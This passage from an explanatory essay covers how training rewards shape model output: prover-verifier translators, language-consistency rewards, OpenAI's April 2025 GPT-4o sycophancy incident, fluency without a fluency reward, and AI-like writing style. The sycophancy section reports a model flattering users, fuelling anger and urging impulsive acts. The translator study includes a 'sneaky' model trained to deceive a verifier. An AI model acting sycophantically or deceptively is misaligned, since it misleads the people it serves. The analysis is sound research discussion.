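Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss in accuracy by training separate models for correctness and clarity. They first train a solver for correctness alone, then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The translator has to keep the solver's final answer, so the rewriting can't make it less accurate.

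A sneaky version of the translator argues for wrong answers, as in the original game. It also receives the correct answer, so it can avoid that answer without first solving the problem.

On school mathematics problems, the method kept almost all of the solver's accuracy:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
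| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8 per cent of cases, but the comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the new method's advantage. The gap of about 35 points is much larger than the original tax, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of the ordinary game gave the prover no room to work through the problem before writing its proof.

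Kim and Lee did no human study, so it is unknown whether the translations help people. They report only that the text generally became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. If the solver wrongly gives 45 km/h, the translator's explanation must also arrive at 45 km/h. The reward discourages the translator from making a wrong answer convincing, since an above-average verifier score then counts against it. But the translator has to infer when the solver is wrong.

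Answer C raises a different problem, because a good translator could replace its unexplained "take off 5" with a valid derivation that the solver never used. That derivation would be enough for a reader who wants to know the right speed, but it wouldn't show a developer how the solver reasons.

### The price of staying in one language

Reinforcement learning on hard problems can also make a model's reasoning harder to read, because the model sometimes switches between languages partway through. A program can measure this switching, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward for language consistency that counteracts it.

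The researchers tested the reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency stayed stable with the reward, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training continued. The reward left performance about the same in mathematics and made it slightly worse in programming. The researchers accepted this drop because people prefer output they can read.

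*Think Natively* (2025) reports that when researchers removed a similar language reward from the training of a small multilingual model, its accuracy rose. But the model then answered every question in English, even those asked in other languages, so it would be useless to someone who can't read English.

These drops are much smaller than the one in the prover-verifier game, but the reward also requires less, because an answer can keep to one language and still be impossible to follow.

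### When users' approval joined the reward

A new reward can upset an existing balance, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT. An update to the GPT-4o model, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its models are trained on several weighted reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update discussed in the post added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

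In a weighted sum, this can happen even if the primary signal's weight stays the same. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 3 points lower on the new signal. If the primary signal has a weight of 1, the flattering answer scores higher overall whenever the new signal's weight is above one third. OpenAI's account doesn't include the actual weights.

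OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment and lists other changes in the same update, including how the model used memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. The case fits the weighted-sum explanation but doesn't isolate the thumbs signal as the cause.

OpenAI's tests before the launch were a poor safeguard. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so the answers that the new reward had encouraged were likely to do well in them too. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI put more trust in the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even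 when the measurements look good.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI noted that even a desirable quality, such as being supportive, can have unintended side effects. It also conceded that one default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

### Fluency that survived without a reward

Rewarding presentation can be risky, and ignoring it can make answers unreadable, but developers may not need to balance a separate reward for every quality they want. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) found in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* that a model could stay fluent without any explicit reward for fluency.

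The starting model had learned Norwegian from a large collection of text. After brief training to imitate 1,000 English conversations, it wrote its own answers to Norwegian prompts, and a judge model, Mistral Nemo, scored them on general qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness. Mistral Nemo itself wrote poor Norwegian.

The researchers compared this policy with a model that had learned by imitating answers machine-translated into Norwegian. Five native speakers compared pairs of answers to 100 prompts for fluency. Counting ties as half a win, the policy won 67.5 per cent of comparisons against the imitating model and 91.8 per cent against its own judge.

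The researchers then repeated the training with eight different judges and measured fluency with an automatic scorer. The scorer is reasonably trustworthy, since it matched the native speakers' clear preferences in 85.5 per cent of cases. The judges' own fluency ranged from 39.0 to 84.2 per cent, but all eight policies scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The correlation between a judge's fluency and its policy's was only 0.067. With eight pairs, this estimate is very imprecise, and the true value could be as high as 0.7. The narrow range of the policies' scores is better evidence that the judge's fluency made little difference.

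Samuel and colleagues think that the policy stayed fluent because it learned only from its own answers, which were fluent from the start. Imitating translated text harmed fluency more. When they used translated conversations instead of English ones in the short imitation stage, the final policy's fluency fell from 94.2 to 91.0 per cent.

The judges may have given fluent answers slightly higher scores without being told to, since a model that writes clumsy Norwegian may still recognise good Norwegian. The researchers also penalised the policy for moving away from its starting point, which would help to preserve its style. They didn't train a policy with an explicit fluency reward for comparison, and such a policy might have done even better.

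These answers stayed fluent, while the school mathematics solutions became unintelligible. One likely reason is that the Norwegian judges read the whole answer, whereas the mathematics grader checked only the final result. If a judge has to understand an answer to score it, the policy has some incentive to remain understandable. This is only a plausible explanation, because the tasks and the length of training also differed. The two studies also measured different qualities: the Norwegian study measured fluency, and the mathematics study measured clarity.

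A large weight on fluency may therefore do little to improve the fluency of a model that already writes well. If the Norwegian result holds elsewhere, a developer could leave fluency out of the reward, track it with a separate test, and reward it only if it declines.

### Polished but less like human writing

Fluent text may still be recognisable as a machine's. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's prose changes between the end of next-word training and its release as an assistant. They describe the typical result as polished, hedged and highly regular in structure, with many affirming phrases.

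Researchers took the openings of human-written scientific abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. For each opening, they compared the human continuation with one by a base model, trained only to predict the next word, and one by the post-trained version of the same model. The generated continuations had to be within 20 per cent of the human one's length.

One measure was how much of each text also appears, word for word, in a large collection of text from before 2023. Starting from each word in turn, the researchers found the longest sequence that occurs in the collection, then averaged the lengths:

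overlap density = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ... + ℓ_N) / N

where N is the number of words in the text and ℓ is the length of the sequence that starts at each word. If a four-word text occurs in the collection as a whole, the lengths are 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the density is 2.5. In all five kinds of writing, human text had the highest density, the base models came next and the post-trained models had the lowest.

The researchers also used programs that try to detect machine-written text. Pangram, one of the most accurate, flagged 98.5 per cent of the post-trained models' texts but only 9.2 per cent of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5 and 2.9 per cent, respectively. Since machines wrote all these texts, the detectors must be responding largely to the style that models acquire in post-training.

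Neither measure shows that the writing got worse. A text that shares fewer phrases with older writing may be more original, and a reader who wants clear instructions may prefer a regular structure. But the results complicate the idea that fluency means natural language, because post-trained models write grammatically yet less like people than the models they started from did.

Raters' preference for an assertive tone doesn't explain this style very well either, because the style includes hedging. Developers may have encouraged caution in other ways, such as through the example answers that models imitate before any reward model is involved. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't separate the effect of those examples from that of the reward.
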